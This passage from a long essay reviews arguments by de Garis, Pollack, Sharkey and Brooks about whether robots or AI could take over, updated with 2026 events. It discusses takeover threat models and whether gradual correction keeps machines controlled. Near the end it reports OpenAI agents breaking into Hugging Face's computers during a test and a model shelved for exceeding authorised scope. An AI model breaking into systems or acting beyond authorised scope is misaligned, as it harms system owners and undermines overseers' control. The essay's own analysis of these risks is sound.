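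He planned to use the machine to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten, by radio. He wanted anyone who watched it to see that "there is a brain behind it". In early 2001 he admitted that he had no artificial brain to show and that designing one would take several more years. The Kyoto laboratory closed that February. He had moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, and won a million-dollar government grant there, but Starlab went bankrupt in June. According to *Hugo de Garis* on the user-edited Transhumanism Wiki, the Kyoto project never produced a working robot controller. De Garis later moved to China, where he evolved modules on circuit boards that cost $1,500 each. In 2008 he began a four-year project there to build a brain of 15,000 modules, and he retired in 2010 (Danaylov, 2012, *Hugo de Garis on AI*).

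### Does hardware yield intelligence?

The project was a small test of de Garis's first premise. He came within a factor of about 13 of his target number of neurons, which he called "not bad", but he did not build an artificial brain. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate of 10¹⁶ bits per second but still far from intelligent.

De Garis knew that processing speed alone would not produce intelligence. He expected neuroscience to supply a theory of intelligence by using molecule-sized robots to explore the living brain. He argued that this must be possible because nature already builds an intelligent brain from a single egg cell. His argument is a good reason to think that a machine as intelligent as a person can exist, but it does not support a particular date or the claim that machines could be "trillions of trillions of times" more intelligent.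 That figure compares processing rates, and nobody has shown that intelligence rises in proportion to them.

Igor Aleksander, a British neural-network researcher, denied that the brain remained puzzling because neural models were too small, according to the Transhumanism Wiki. Later experience supported de Garis's view that hardware would matter a great deal, but not his view of what else would be needed. The language models of the 2020s became far more capable as developers trained larger networks with more computing power. The developers also used vast quantities of text, and they needed neither a theory of the brain nor a library of hand-connected modules.

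### A builder who raised the alarm

De Garis said he felt "schizophrenic" about his work. Privately he was a Cosmist. To explain why, he imagined a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so they could never evolve into larger creatures. The bacteria would have been better off, since larger creatures ate them in enormous numbers, but there would have been no Einstein or Beethoven. De Garis thought that refusing to build artilects would be a similar tragedy, and wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people.

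The comparison leaves out the main reason for objecting to the death of humanity, which is that people suffer and have plans for their lives, while bacteria, as far as anyone knows, do not.

Publicly, de Garis was a Terran. He wanted people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that he might go down in history as the "father of gigadeath".

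De Garis nevertheless thought it was too early to stop, because human-level machines were decades away and robots would meanwhile take over boring and dangerous work. This would be reasonable if people could easily stop later, but he had also argued that commercial and military momentum would make artilects almost impossible to prevent. If he was right, the best time to stop was at the beginning, while he was one of the few people doing the work.

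Goertzel thought de Garis's contradictions were far worse than those of Bill Joy or the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who were only indirectly involved in the technologies they warned about. De Garis also had a reason to make brain building sound momentous, since he needed larger grants for each new machine and dreamed of national projects that would spend billions. But he did not try to raise money by exaggerating how soon artilects would arrive, since he expected to die before anyone built one.

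### Would people divide into two camps?

De Garis drew his evidence from his own lectures. At the end, he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that these machines might wipe humanity out. He had first expected about 10% to say yes, but the result was usually between 40% and 60%.

The voters had come to hear about artilects, had just listened to de Garis describe them as gods, and could answer only yes or no. He himself noticed that most of them were "highly ambivalent". Their ambivalence suggests a less bitter conflict than the one he expected from such an even split. Someone who votes yes with serious misgivings is unlikely to fight in a war of extermination, and might accept a delay or a legal limit on how intelligent machines may become.

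A third group, the Cyborgs or Cyborgists, would add components to their own brains until they became artilects themselves. Some of them hoped to avoid the war by having everyone convert together. De Garis thought this naive, because people would not all convert at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, the Terrans would say that she had killed the child and put an artilect in its place. They would hate cyborgs as much as artilects, and would be even more frightened because they could not easily tell a cyborg from a person.

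Real people fit the scheme badly, as Warwick's case shows. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, he told de Garis that he opposed building artilects. De Garis classed him as a Terran and felt a shiver, thinking of the early debates between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks before the Russian civil war. But Warwick was trying to turn himself into a cyborg, so the Terrans would have wanted to kill him too.

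### War or regulation?

Even a bitterly divided public does not have to go to war. De Garis often compared the dispute he predicted with the one between capitalism and communism. That conflict caused revolutions and many regional wars, but the two superpowers never fought the all-out war they had both prepared for, partly because each expected to be destroyed in it. The Cosmists and Terrans would have the same reason to avoid war.

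Goertzel doubted that there would be another world war. If there was one, he expected it to be about "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". He still thought the dilemma was real, and expected the argument between supporters and opponents of AI to be a large part of public debate for a century, mixed up with the usual human conflicts. Chris Malcolm, the Edinburgh roboticist, called de Garis's scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories", according to the Transhumanism Wiki.

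De Garis relied on rivalry between the United States and China to explain why nobody could stop the building of artilects. But he also expected a world government by the time of the war, which would have ended most of that rivalry. If the Terrans controlled that government, they could ban artilects, inspect laboratories and imprison anyone who broke the law, so they would have little reason to kill millions.

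A defender of the forecast could reply that no ban would work if a few people could build an artilect in secret, and a machine the size of a grain of sugar would be easy to hide. This is the best argument for expecting violence, but it also counts against the first strike, because a purge would miss hidden builders for the same reasons inspectors would.

De Garis's dismissal of the "Terminator" scenario depends on progress being slow. People can become alarmed in time only if machines improve in steps that everyone can see, such as a better household robot every few years. Brooks drew a much more optimistic conclusion from a similar premise. But in the manuscript, de Garis accepted that artificial brains might become much more intelligent "perhaps very quickly". In that case, the Terrans would have no time to organise, and the danger would come from the machines after all.

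In 2001 de Garis bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. By 2026 people were arguing about advanced AI at the highest levels of government, but they had not divided as he forecast. The nearest thing to a Terran programme was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, but only until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Some of the builders also wanted restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, wanted regulation (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety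 rules*). President Trump resisted, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Leading builders were therefore asking for limits that the president did not want to impose, whereas de Garis's forecast implied that the companies would be the Cosmists and the government would be under pressure to stop them.

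## Jordan Pollack and the argument that robots could not do it

On 31 August 2000 the New York Times reported on its front page that two scientists at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, Jordan Pollack and Hod Lipson, had made a robot that made its own robots. Bill Joy had warned about self-copying robots that spring, and Pollack's laboratory seemed to be building them. But Pollack thought fears of an uprising were fantasy, mainly because robots were not capable of one and would not be for a very long time.

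### How a computer bred three robots

In most earlier experiments with evolved robots, people designed the body and a program improved only the controller. *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) described a program that evolved both together. Its robots were made of bars, joints, artificial neurons and actuators (motors that lengthen or shorten a bar). The program represented each robot as a string of numbers that specified where its joints were, which bars connected them, how strongly its neurons affected one another and which neuron drove which bar. It then evolved these descriptions in a repeating loop.

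1. It started with 200 empty robots, which had no bars and no neurons.
2. It picked a robot to copy, favouring those with higher scores.
3. It made at least one random change to the copy. It could alter the length of a bar, add or remove a loose bar or neuron, split a bar in two, or attach a neuron to a bar so that the bar could move.
4. It simulated the new robot on an endless flat floor for 12 cycles of its neural network. The score was the distance between where the robot's centre of mass started and where it finished.
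5. It put the new robot in place of a randomly chosen old one and went back to step 2.

A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations. Typically no robot moved for the first several tens of generations, because a robot cannot move until a neuron with a changing output happens to be attached to a bar.

A second program turned the points and lines of selected winners into solid shapes, and a commercial 3D printer built each body in plastic. It printed every joint in one piece, with the ball already inside the socket. Each robot took 12 to 22 hours to print.

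| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality, adjusted for the real robot's smaller size |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

All three robots moved the same way they had in simulation, but only the Tetrahedron went as far. The Arrow covered 38% of its simulated distance, and the Pusher, which had the best simulated score, covered 27%. Their limbs slipped on the real floor because the simulation had modelled friction badly.

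The Arrow pushed with two side limbs while it pulled in its middle, then did the reverse. It was also symmetrical, although nothing in the program required or rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that symmetrical robots move in straighter lines and so travel farther from where they started. Pollack told HPCwire (2000) that the gaits were all surprising because no human had worked out how to produce them.

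### What people still did by hand

Lipson and Pollack wrote that, apart from snapping in the motors, the only human work was to tell the simulation what kinds of robot the printer could make. But people had also chosen the goal and designed the standard bar, joint and motor mounting that the second program combined. Other people had made the motors, the control chip, the plastic and the printer.

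The robots also had no sensors, so they could not react to anything around them. Maja Mataric, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told HPCwire that designing a body automatically and then manufacturing it was an amazing feat, but that it was not at all clear how to do the same for a sensor.

The robots also could not reproduce. A computer and a printer made the crawlers, but the crawlers could not make anything, and the printer could not make another printer. Lipson and Pollack still called the whole system "a primitive replicating robot". They added, citing Joy's essay, that many further steps would be needed before the technology became dangerous. The following April, Pollack more accurately said that the method was not self-replicating.

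### Why Pollack rejected both visions

In January 2005 Pollack published an essay in Wired, "Ethics for the Robot Age", in which he wrote that most people's expectations of robots came from fantasy. He thought both the optimists and the pessimists were wrong. The optimists hoped that robots would double in quality every 18 months, as chips did, and bring about a life of ease like the one in the cartoon "The Jetsons". The pessimists feared that humanoid robots would reproduce, become more intelligent and wipe out humanity.

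He had given his reasons at length in an interview four years earlier. Pollack (2001), in *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, expected hundreds of kinds of dumb, specialised machine, each doing one job, such as shovelling a path or cleaning a swimming pool, but no general-purpose humanoid robot "for centuries". He considered cash machines and inkjet printers the real robots of the day because they combined a program with hardware and earned back what they cost.

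Much of Pollack's case was about money. He supposed that a robot vacuum cleaner would cost $5 million to develop and $5,000 to buy, when anyone could get an ordinary one for $100 and pay someone $8 an hour to push it. He also imagined ten engineers who each earned $100,000 a year and spent five years designing a robot that sold only ten copies. He said each copy would have to sell for $10 million. On his figures, the engineers' pay comes to $5 million, or $500,000 per robot, so he overstated the price by a factor of 20, though few customers would pay $500,000 either.

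The vacuum cleaner was an unlucky example, because iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200 and went on to sell millions. But the Roomba was the kind of specialised machine Pollack expected, and it did not bring a robot maid any closer.

Pollack's argument from cost has two larger weaknesses. First, his experiment was meant to remove that cost by replacing expensive engineers with software. If it had succeeded, he would have lost one of his reasons for thinking capable robots were far off. Second, the argument is weakest for the most dangerous machines. Lipson and Pollack had written that mass production could pay for a robot's design only in toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines. Armies buy in bulk and do not expect their weapons to earn a profit.

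Pollack's other main reason was complexity. He said in the 2001 interview that the largest programs anyone could build had about ten million lines of code, while a brain or an animal was as complex as ten billion lines. Closing that thousandfold gap in 15 years would require programs to double in size every 18 months, but he thought the limits of software engineering had been clear for two decades. Faster chips do not help programmers understand what they have written. This answers Joy, who had said little about who would write the software for his intelligent robots.

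Pollack ruled out self-replication. He said no robot would "eat an old fax machine to make babies" or control the factories and natural resources it needed to manufacture itself. The first claim is a fair point about engineering, because motors and chips require materials and processes that no robot carries around. The second depends partly on whether factory owners let machines take control, and Warwick argued that they would because automation pays.

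In the Wired essay, Pollack wanted people to ask other questions. The Slashdot user balancedi, in *Ethical Questions For The Age Of Robots*, listed several, including whether robots should eat, whether they should excrete, and whether they should be like us or we should be like them. Judging by other readers' replies, Pollack also seems to have asked whether robots should carry weapons and receive patents. Some readers found the list absurd. One objected that eating and excreting were matters of engineering, not ethics, but others pointed out that every working machine uses energy and produces waste, and that a robot would compete with people for resources however it got its power. The patent question was a natural one for Pollack, because his software had invented mechanisms that a person could once have patented.

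These are all questions about what people should build and allow. They make sense only if people can still decide, so they depend on Pollack's argument that robots would remain unable to take that power away.

### The general argument

Pollack's case is one version of a broader argument that robots would be unable to rebel. An uprising would need robots that can move about, keep themselves powered, replace their losses and understand what is happening around them. Faster chips alone do not provide any of these abilities.

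The body of Honda's ASIMO robot improved more slowly than Pollack's optimists hoped. Its top speed tripled between 2004 and 2011, but doubling every 18 months, as they hoped, would have brought it to about 75 km/h. It still ran out of power in under an hour. Pollack's laboratory needed most of a day to print one plastic crawler, and a person then had to fit the motors. An army of robots would also need mines, factories and transport. Gates's example of the door and the window suggests that robots' common sense was no further along.

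However, Brooks measured progress by the distance a robot could travel without help, which had doubled about every two years, close to the rate for chips. Faster computers help robots find a route, because that depends heavily on interpreting sensor data, but they do much less to improve batteries or legs. The claim that progress in chips does not carry over to robots is therefore true of only some abilities, and a sceptic has to say which ones an uprising would need.

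### Noel Sharkey's doubts about machine intelligence

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, went further than Pollack. In 2009 he told New Scientist that machines were not becoming intelligent, at least in the way animals are. The World of Weird Things blog post *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009), which welcomed the interview, quotes his view that the person who designs the algorithms is intelligent, "not the machine itself". Sharkey saw AI as outstanding engineering that could help people model living systems but could not replace them.

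He also had an explanation for why people thought otherwise. About three years earlier, he and Amanda Sharkey had placed robots in a tradition going back to ancient automata, which people treated as a kind of conjuring. Making Science Public's *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* (2026) quotes their conclusion that AI and robotics "in some ways" form "a science of illusion", and extends it to chatbots.

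The Sharkeys were right that people see life in machines too readily. But an illusion of intelligence does not explain how a driverless car crossed 132 miles of desert, and DARPA measured the crossing. If a machine can do something dangerous, it makes little difference to the victims whether the programmer deserves the credit for its intelligence.

The programmer probably does not always deserve the credit, either. Nobody at Brandeis thought of the Arrow's gait, and Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess themselves. In *Mindless Intelligence* (2006), Pollack argued that AI had stalled because researchers were too preoccupied with simulating the human mind. He urged them to study the intelligence of other natural systems, such as evolution, which designed eyes and wings without thinking. If he was right, a machine could become very capable without anything that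 Sharkey would call true intelligence.

In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), Sharkey said the threat came from people who gave "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not from a superintelligent "Terminator". After six months reading US Air Force plans, he was frightened by the prospect of armed robots that would decide for themselves whom to kill and when. Despite advances in speech and face recognition, such robots could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and no software could judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require.

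The same lack of intelligence that makes an uprising unlikely therefore makes an armed robot more dangerous to the people near it, so robots' stupidity doesn't make them harmless. Sharkey could consistently believe both that an uprising was unlikely and that armed robots were dangerous, because robots that massacre people by mistake are not rebelling.

### How long would robots remain incapable?

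The argument that robots are incapable of rebelling depends on when capable machines will be built. Someone can accept that a machine as capable as a person could exist and still expect never to meet one, a distinction the computer scientist Humphrys (1997) made in the title of his Cambridge talk, *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*. Such a view needs a reliable way of predicting how fast research will go, and no one in this dispute had one.

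Forecasters on the other side did badly too. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that robots would match human intelligence in forty years. In the *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that ten years had passed and the forecast was still forty years away, and Moravec asked for patience.

In his shorter-term forecasts, Pollack was too pessimistic about the vacuum cleaner and too optimistic about his own method. He thought it could lead by 2010 to an industry that automatically designed and manufactured simple machines, but in 2007 Gates was still complaining that robot designers usually started from scratch.

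Pollack expected machines' incapacity to be temporary. In *AI Will Arise*, Pollack (2007) wrote that machines would one day be intelligent enough for people to treat them as living creatures. He imagined animated salespeople on web pages, which programmers would improve by teaching them to exploit human psychological weaknesses. The toy industry would supply cheap humanoid puppets. The intelligence to put inside them would come last, emerging without direct programming once researchers had reproduced the open-ended way evolution creates complexity.

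He was right that nobody would write such a machine line by line. By then he estimated that software became unmanageable somewhere between ten million and a hundred million lines, while an animal's mind would need tens of billions. The developers of the language models of the 2020s avoided this limit in a different way from the one he expected. They wrote fairly short programs that adjusted billions of numbers in a neural network until it predicted text well, and no one had to write or understand those numbers. The gap between ten million lines and ten billion was a limit only on software written line by line, though in 2001 it looked like a good reason to expect a very long wait.

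### Humanoid robots and software agents in 2026

Robot bodies improved more slowly. Brooks (2017) had complained of hysteria about how powerful robots and AI would become and how quickly. In a 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he wrote about the humanoid robots that were attracting large investments. Several companies hoped to teach them manual skills with videos of people at work. Brooks objected that videos do not record what the hands feel, and that people depend on touch for almost everything they do with their fingers. Mataric had raised a related difficulty about the Brandeis crawlers 25 years earlier.

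By October 2026 humanoid robots could sprint and box, according to Robohub, a robotics news site. This is far beyond what ASIMO could do, and it makes "centuries" look like a poor estimate, at least for a humanoid's athletic abilities. But sprinting and boxing don't require a robot to thread a cable or repair a motor, so they don't answer Brooks's objection.

Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, advanced much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. These were mostly software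 tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Even so, the results greatly weakened the case for dismissing an uprising on the grounds that machines could not plan or carry out long tasks.

Pollack did not quite assume, as the argument from incapacity usually does, that a dangerous machine needs a robot body. In the 2001 interview he saw "a very slight risk" that a large network of computers might become self-aware, and said he had once proposed that the Pentagon watch the communications and power networks for signs of artificial life. He was more worried about ordinary computer viruses, which he thought could cripple critical infrastructure. An attack that needed no robot body took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR described the break-in the following month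 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Software can also get people to do physical work for it, by paying or deceiving them, and then it does not need dexterity of its own. Pollack's imagined salespeople, skilled at exploiting human weaknesses, would have been good at recruiting such help.

Software agents still depend on people to run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. Agents that killed those people before robots could do the same work would soon stop running. The limits of robot bodies in 2026 are therefore still a strong argument against a war of extermination by machines acting in their own interest. They are a much weaker argument against a takeover in which people go on doing the physical work, and they offer little protection against an agent that does not foresee the consequences of its actions.

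## Rodney Brooks and the argument that dangerous robots would not be built by surprise

Rodney Brooks argued that people would improve robots gradually and correct whatever they disliked along the way, so a robot able to take over the world could not catch them unprepared. Unlike Pollack's argument, his does not depend on robots staying clumsy.

When he made this argument in 2002, Brooks directed MIT's 230-person Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and chaired iRobot. The Los Angeles Times (2002), reviewing his book "Flesh and Machines", called him "the irrepressible Pied Piper of robotics". In *Not Quite HAL 9000, but It Vacuums*, an interview for Newsweek, Baker (2008) credited him with helping to bring about a late-1980s "paradigm shift" in how engineers built robots.

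### Robots built in layers

When Brooks began working in robotics, the world's few mobile robots planned every move. A robot sensed the room, computed for 15 minutes on a mainframe, moved a couple of feet and started again, as he recalled in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview for the website Edge. The robot's plans did not allow for anything else in the room moving.

Brooks designed robots without a central plan. His approach, which came to be called behaviour-based robotics, uses simple layers that each link sensing directly to action. In an early design, the bottom layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and a higher one could override a lower one. No part of the robot held a map of the room. The day he first switched it on, it wandered about without hitting anything and avoided people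 who walked up to it. Brooks later wrote that both referees advised against publishing his paper on the design, but the editor printed it anyway.

An engineer working this way can test one layer before adding the next. Brooks applies much the same idea to the whole future of robots in his argument about a takeover.

By the late 1990s Brooks's group was building humanoids. The best known, Cog, had a head, arms and moving eyes, and a bank of computers processed what it saw. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) recounts a visit to the laboratory by Sherry Turkle, who studied how people relate to computers and had long been critical of AI. She found herself competing with another visitor for Cog's attention. But in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, Brooks (2000) wrote that such robots could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board, or recognise that they were the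 same robot as the day before.

### No takeover without warning

Brooks made the argument most briefly in *Flesh, robots and God*, a February 2002 interview in Salon. The interviewer had just seen "Westworld", a film in which a robot gunslinger becomes a real killer, and asked about the chances of creating monsters. Brooks answered in four steps.

1. Engineers will not build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. They will build robots incrementally, one after another, over the next 20 to 40 years.
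2. As they do so, people will see how the robots behave and decide which traits they like.
3. If people find that they "don't like uppity robots", they will put controls in them.
4. No robot will therefore become intelligent enough to take over the world all of a sudden.

Brooks repeated the argument fifteen years later, in 2017. He wrote that long before there was a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of people, there would be arrogant machines, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, and then belligerent ones that were less intelligent. He concluded that people would have plenty of experience with such machines before a superintelligent one arrived.

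Salon also asked about a fiendish genius who builds a Frankenstein robot alone. Brooks compared this to somebody building a 747 in his backyard. He did not explain the comparison, but an airliner has too many parts and needs too many specialists for one person to build it unnoticed. The comparison has held up well for AI, since the most capable models of the 2020s came from companies with large staffs and enormous data centres.

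The 747 comparison works less well for copying. A thief who steals the drawings of a 747 still has to build the aircraft, but someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. The comparison also provides no reassurance about what large organisations might build, since Boeing did build the 747.

### People who are part machine

Brooks had already given another reason for dismissing a takeover. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) wrote that robots would never take over because there would be no purely human "us" to take over from. Thousands of deaf people already had inner-ear implants connected directly to their nerves, and a researcher in his laboratory who had lost both legs walked on robotic ones. Brooks expected schoolchildren to get internet implants, and thought that people who were part machine would stay "a step ahead"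 of pure robots. He kept this view in the book. The Stanford lecture slides *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* quote a passage in which he says that people, by redesigning their own bodies, "will be taking over from ourselves".

Warwick urged people to become cyborgs so they could escape the machines, but Brooks thought they would do so anyway, for ordinary medical and competitive reasons. Brooks's forecast has the same weakness as Warwick's defence, because the brain would become the slowest part of any cyborg. Robots would probably also get each improvement first, because a new part for a robot does not require surgery or years of medical trials.

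### Emotions and rights

Unlike some sceptics, Brooks thought machine minds were possible. In "Flesh and Machines" he argues that people are machines, made of molecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry, and that people have emotions. Being a machine therefore does not rule out having emotions or consciousness.

Brooks argued that a machine could have feelings by imagining an exact manufactured copy of a person, which would surely have them, and then changing the copy a little at a time until it was made of silicon and steel. The argument assumes that none of the changes removes the feelings. The philosopher John Searle thought that silicon could not do what neurons do, and Brooks called him "just plain confused". But Brooks admitted that the dispute rested on beliefs that neither side would give up.

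Brooks did not claim that any existing robot had real emotions. Kismet, a sociable robot in his laboratory, had a "loneliness" level that fell only when it detected a human face. As the level rose, Kismet became more interested in skin-coloured objects and was more likely to react to small annoyances with fear or anger. iRobot put a simpler system into a doll called My Real Baby. When a prototype began crying for its bottle, Jim Lynch, the engineer who had designed its electronics, hurried off to find one, although he could have switched the doll off. Brooks said that everyone involved considered the doll's emotions fake.

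Brooks suspected that robots fell short of living things because researchers were missing some mathematical idea, which he called "the juice". He thought people might not be clever enough to find it. He liked a story his colleague Patrick Winston told about a pet raccoon that was very good with its hands but, as far as Winston could tell, would never build a robot raccoon.

If people did succeed, Brooks expected two kinds of robot. The first would be appliances that did chores and factory work, and people would worry about them no more than they worry about refrigerators. People would feel empathy for the second kind, and one day those robots would ask for better treatment. In the shorter version for Time, *Will Robots Rise Up And Demand Their Rights?*, Brooks wrote that people would eventually want to give such robots "the same inalienable rights that humans enjoy".

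This is compatible with dismissing the possibility of a rebellion. If engineers can choose whether to give a robot feelings, they will leave them out of the robots that do the hard work, and those robots will not resent it. The robots with feelings will be ones that people already like, so they may get their rights by asking.

However, Brooks also wrote that humans had "a sad record" of granting equal rights to one another, and he compared the robots' position to slavery. A robot that wants rights and does not get them has a reason to oppose its makers, which is one of the conditions for an uprising. Brooks's remedy for uppity robots, adding controls, is a simple repair for a disobedient vacuum cleaner, but an engineer who used it on a robot that deserved rights would be behaving rather like a slave owner.

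Brooks advised people to be careful what they build. Engineers could follow this advice only if they knew which designs produce feelings, and he thought nobody did. He described the study of consciousness as "completely prescientific", and said that if a robot one day announced it was conscious, people would have to take its word for it.

### Can small steps hide a large change?

The imaginary copy of a person turned into silicon and steel through changes that were each too small to matter, and a machine's abilities can change in a similar way. "Flesh and Machines" gives the example of Deep Blue, which chose its chess moves in essentially the same way as a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, by searching through possible positions. Greenblatt's program examined a few hundred positions per second, and Deep Blue examined 200 million. Kasparov said after his defeat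 in 1997 that the machine had played as though it had a plan. Deep Blue had no planning stage, but its search had become deep enough to look like planning.

Chess also gives Brooks some support, because anyone who followed computer chess could watch the machines improve for decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Computers were good enough for amateur tournaments by the mid-1960s, and Deep Blue lost an earlier match to Kasparov.

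Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a harder case for him. In his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that its success took thirty years and that no one saw it coming. He was arguing that AI does not improve on a regular schedule the way computer chips did, and he accepted that other neglected lines of research might also produce sudden jumps. This is difficult to reconcile with his assurance in the same essay that superintelligent machines would not suddenly surprise anyone. He could reply that a new technique still takes years to turn into a machine that could threaten people.

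In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers described a case in which there might not be years of warning. He imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI around noon one Friday and that everyone went off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He noted that electronics is six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. At the lower figure, the machine would do nearly 8,000 years of thinking before the staff came back at nine on Monday morning.

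That calculation probably overstates the danger. Kuipers acknowledged that the brain does far more things at once than any computer of the time, which offsets much of the difference in speed. The first human-level AI might well run slower than a person, even on the fastest computer its builders could afford. Kuipers's example still shows that Brooks took for granted that people would have time between steps to examine what they had made.

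Another weakness of Brooks's sequence from arrogant machines to belligerent ones is that it assumes a dangerous fault appears first in a mild form and then gets worse. Sometimes the fault stays the same while the machine becomes more powerful. A program that ignores the limits of its task is a nuisance if it can only fill up a disk, but dangerous if it can break into other people's computers. Users who had put up with the fault for years might not think to fix it in time.

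### Would the builders notice?

iRobot had a sensible way of finding faults. Before My Real Baby went into mass production, employees took turns "baby-sitting" the prototypes for an hour each. They wrote down anything that went wrong and what had happened just before. In this way the company found bugs that arose deep in the interactions among hundreds of programs running at once.

No one at iRobot had chosen those faults. Brooks's book also describes a case in which a designer got what he had asked for but did not want it. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures by letting the ones that moved best reproduce, much as Lipson and Pollack did later. His first measure of movement covered only a few seconds and did not penalise vertical motion, so he soon had very tall creatures that scored well by falling over. Other creatures moved by beating their bodies with their own limbs,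 which worked only because of a mistake in the simulated physics.

Observers can also see abilities that a robot does not have. Brooks once watched a videotape in which a robot and his student Cynthia Breazeal took turns playing with a whiteboard eraser. Nobody had programmed the robot to take turns. Brooks concluded that Breazeal had created the pattern herself from movements the robot could already make, as a mother does with a small child.

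In each of these cases, people learned what the machine did by running it and watching. This method is a good way to improve a doll or a simulation, because failures do almost no harm. For a machine that could do serious damage, the method works only if the first failure is small and somebody sees it.

Brooks had less to say about the controls that people would add. In 2017 he dismissed the hope of proving mathematically that an AI system's goals matched those of humans. He pointed out that large teams could not even prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. The same difficulty makes it hard to be sure that a control will work. Brooks answered that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". Horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own, so they are a fair example of useful agents that nobody fully controls. But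 they are less intelligent than their riders, and the dispute is about machines that might be at least as intelligent as people.

### Would competition let them stop?

Brooks said that "we" would decide which traits robots should have. That "we" includes engineers, companies, customers and governments, who often want different things. A family can return a vacuum cleaner it dislikes, but the people who face an armed robot did not buy it, and the army that did may want the traits they would object to. In Warwick's arms race, everyone can see countries removing people from their defences step by step, and no country dares to stop. In the 2017 essay, Brooks set military robots aside as "a very different issue".

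Companies face a milder form of the same pressure. A firm that delays a product to remove a bad trait may lose customers to a firm that doesn't. This helps explain why Dario Amodei, who could have slowed Anthropic on his own authority, called in 2026 for companies to coordinate. Building in small steps gives people many chances to stop, but competition gives them a reason to continue each time.

De Garis, by contrast, expected people who watched robots improve to overreact and go to war. Advance warning gives people time to act, but they may still act unwisely or disagree about what to do.

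### From "no surprise" to "centuries"

Brooks gave a keynote at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007 (Lamis, 2007, *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*). The singularity is the idea that the first machine more intelligent than humans would design a better one, which would design a better one still. In his introduction to *The Singularity*, a June 2008 special report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Glenn Zorpette describes a version in which each generation takes days or weeks.

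Brooks contributed an article, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), to the same report. He still believed that people would one day build a machine with human-level intelligence, and that it would have emotions and even consciousness. But he thought powerful AI was already evolving alongside people, in a kind of symbiosis, and would not arrive in a technological "big bang". This view combined his two earlier reasons, that robots would be built gradually and that people would merge with machines.

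By November 2014 Brooks was relying on a different argument. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he said it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning could help a machine recognise a picture of a cat but did not give it any intentions. To be successfully malevolent, an AI would have to understand the world, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or tools that could beat theirs. He used the Roomba to show how far off this was. The robot circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt rattling in its suction system, but it does not know that people or houses exist. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. He later told the writer Martin Ford that nothing yet came close to an insect.

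This argument is weaker than the one he made in 2002 because, like Pollack's, it depends on when powerful machines arrive. The date matters little if people really do inspect and correct each new machine, as he argued in 2002. Brooks also undermined the 2014 argument himself by citing Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. He concluded that everyone was guessing, which would make his own estimate of "centuries" a guess too.

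The 30 years do not end until 2044, and in 2025 Brooks was still making a reasonable case that robots lacked dexterous hands. His claim about intentions now looks weaker. By 2026, developers were using deep learning to build agents that worked toward a goal for hours. Philosophers can dispute whether such an agent intends anything, but it does not have to be malevolent to break into a computer in order to complete a task.

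### A shelved model and several break-ins

In September 2026 Reuters published *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but in the company's tests it did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised.

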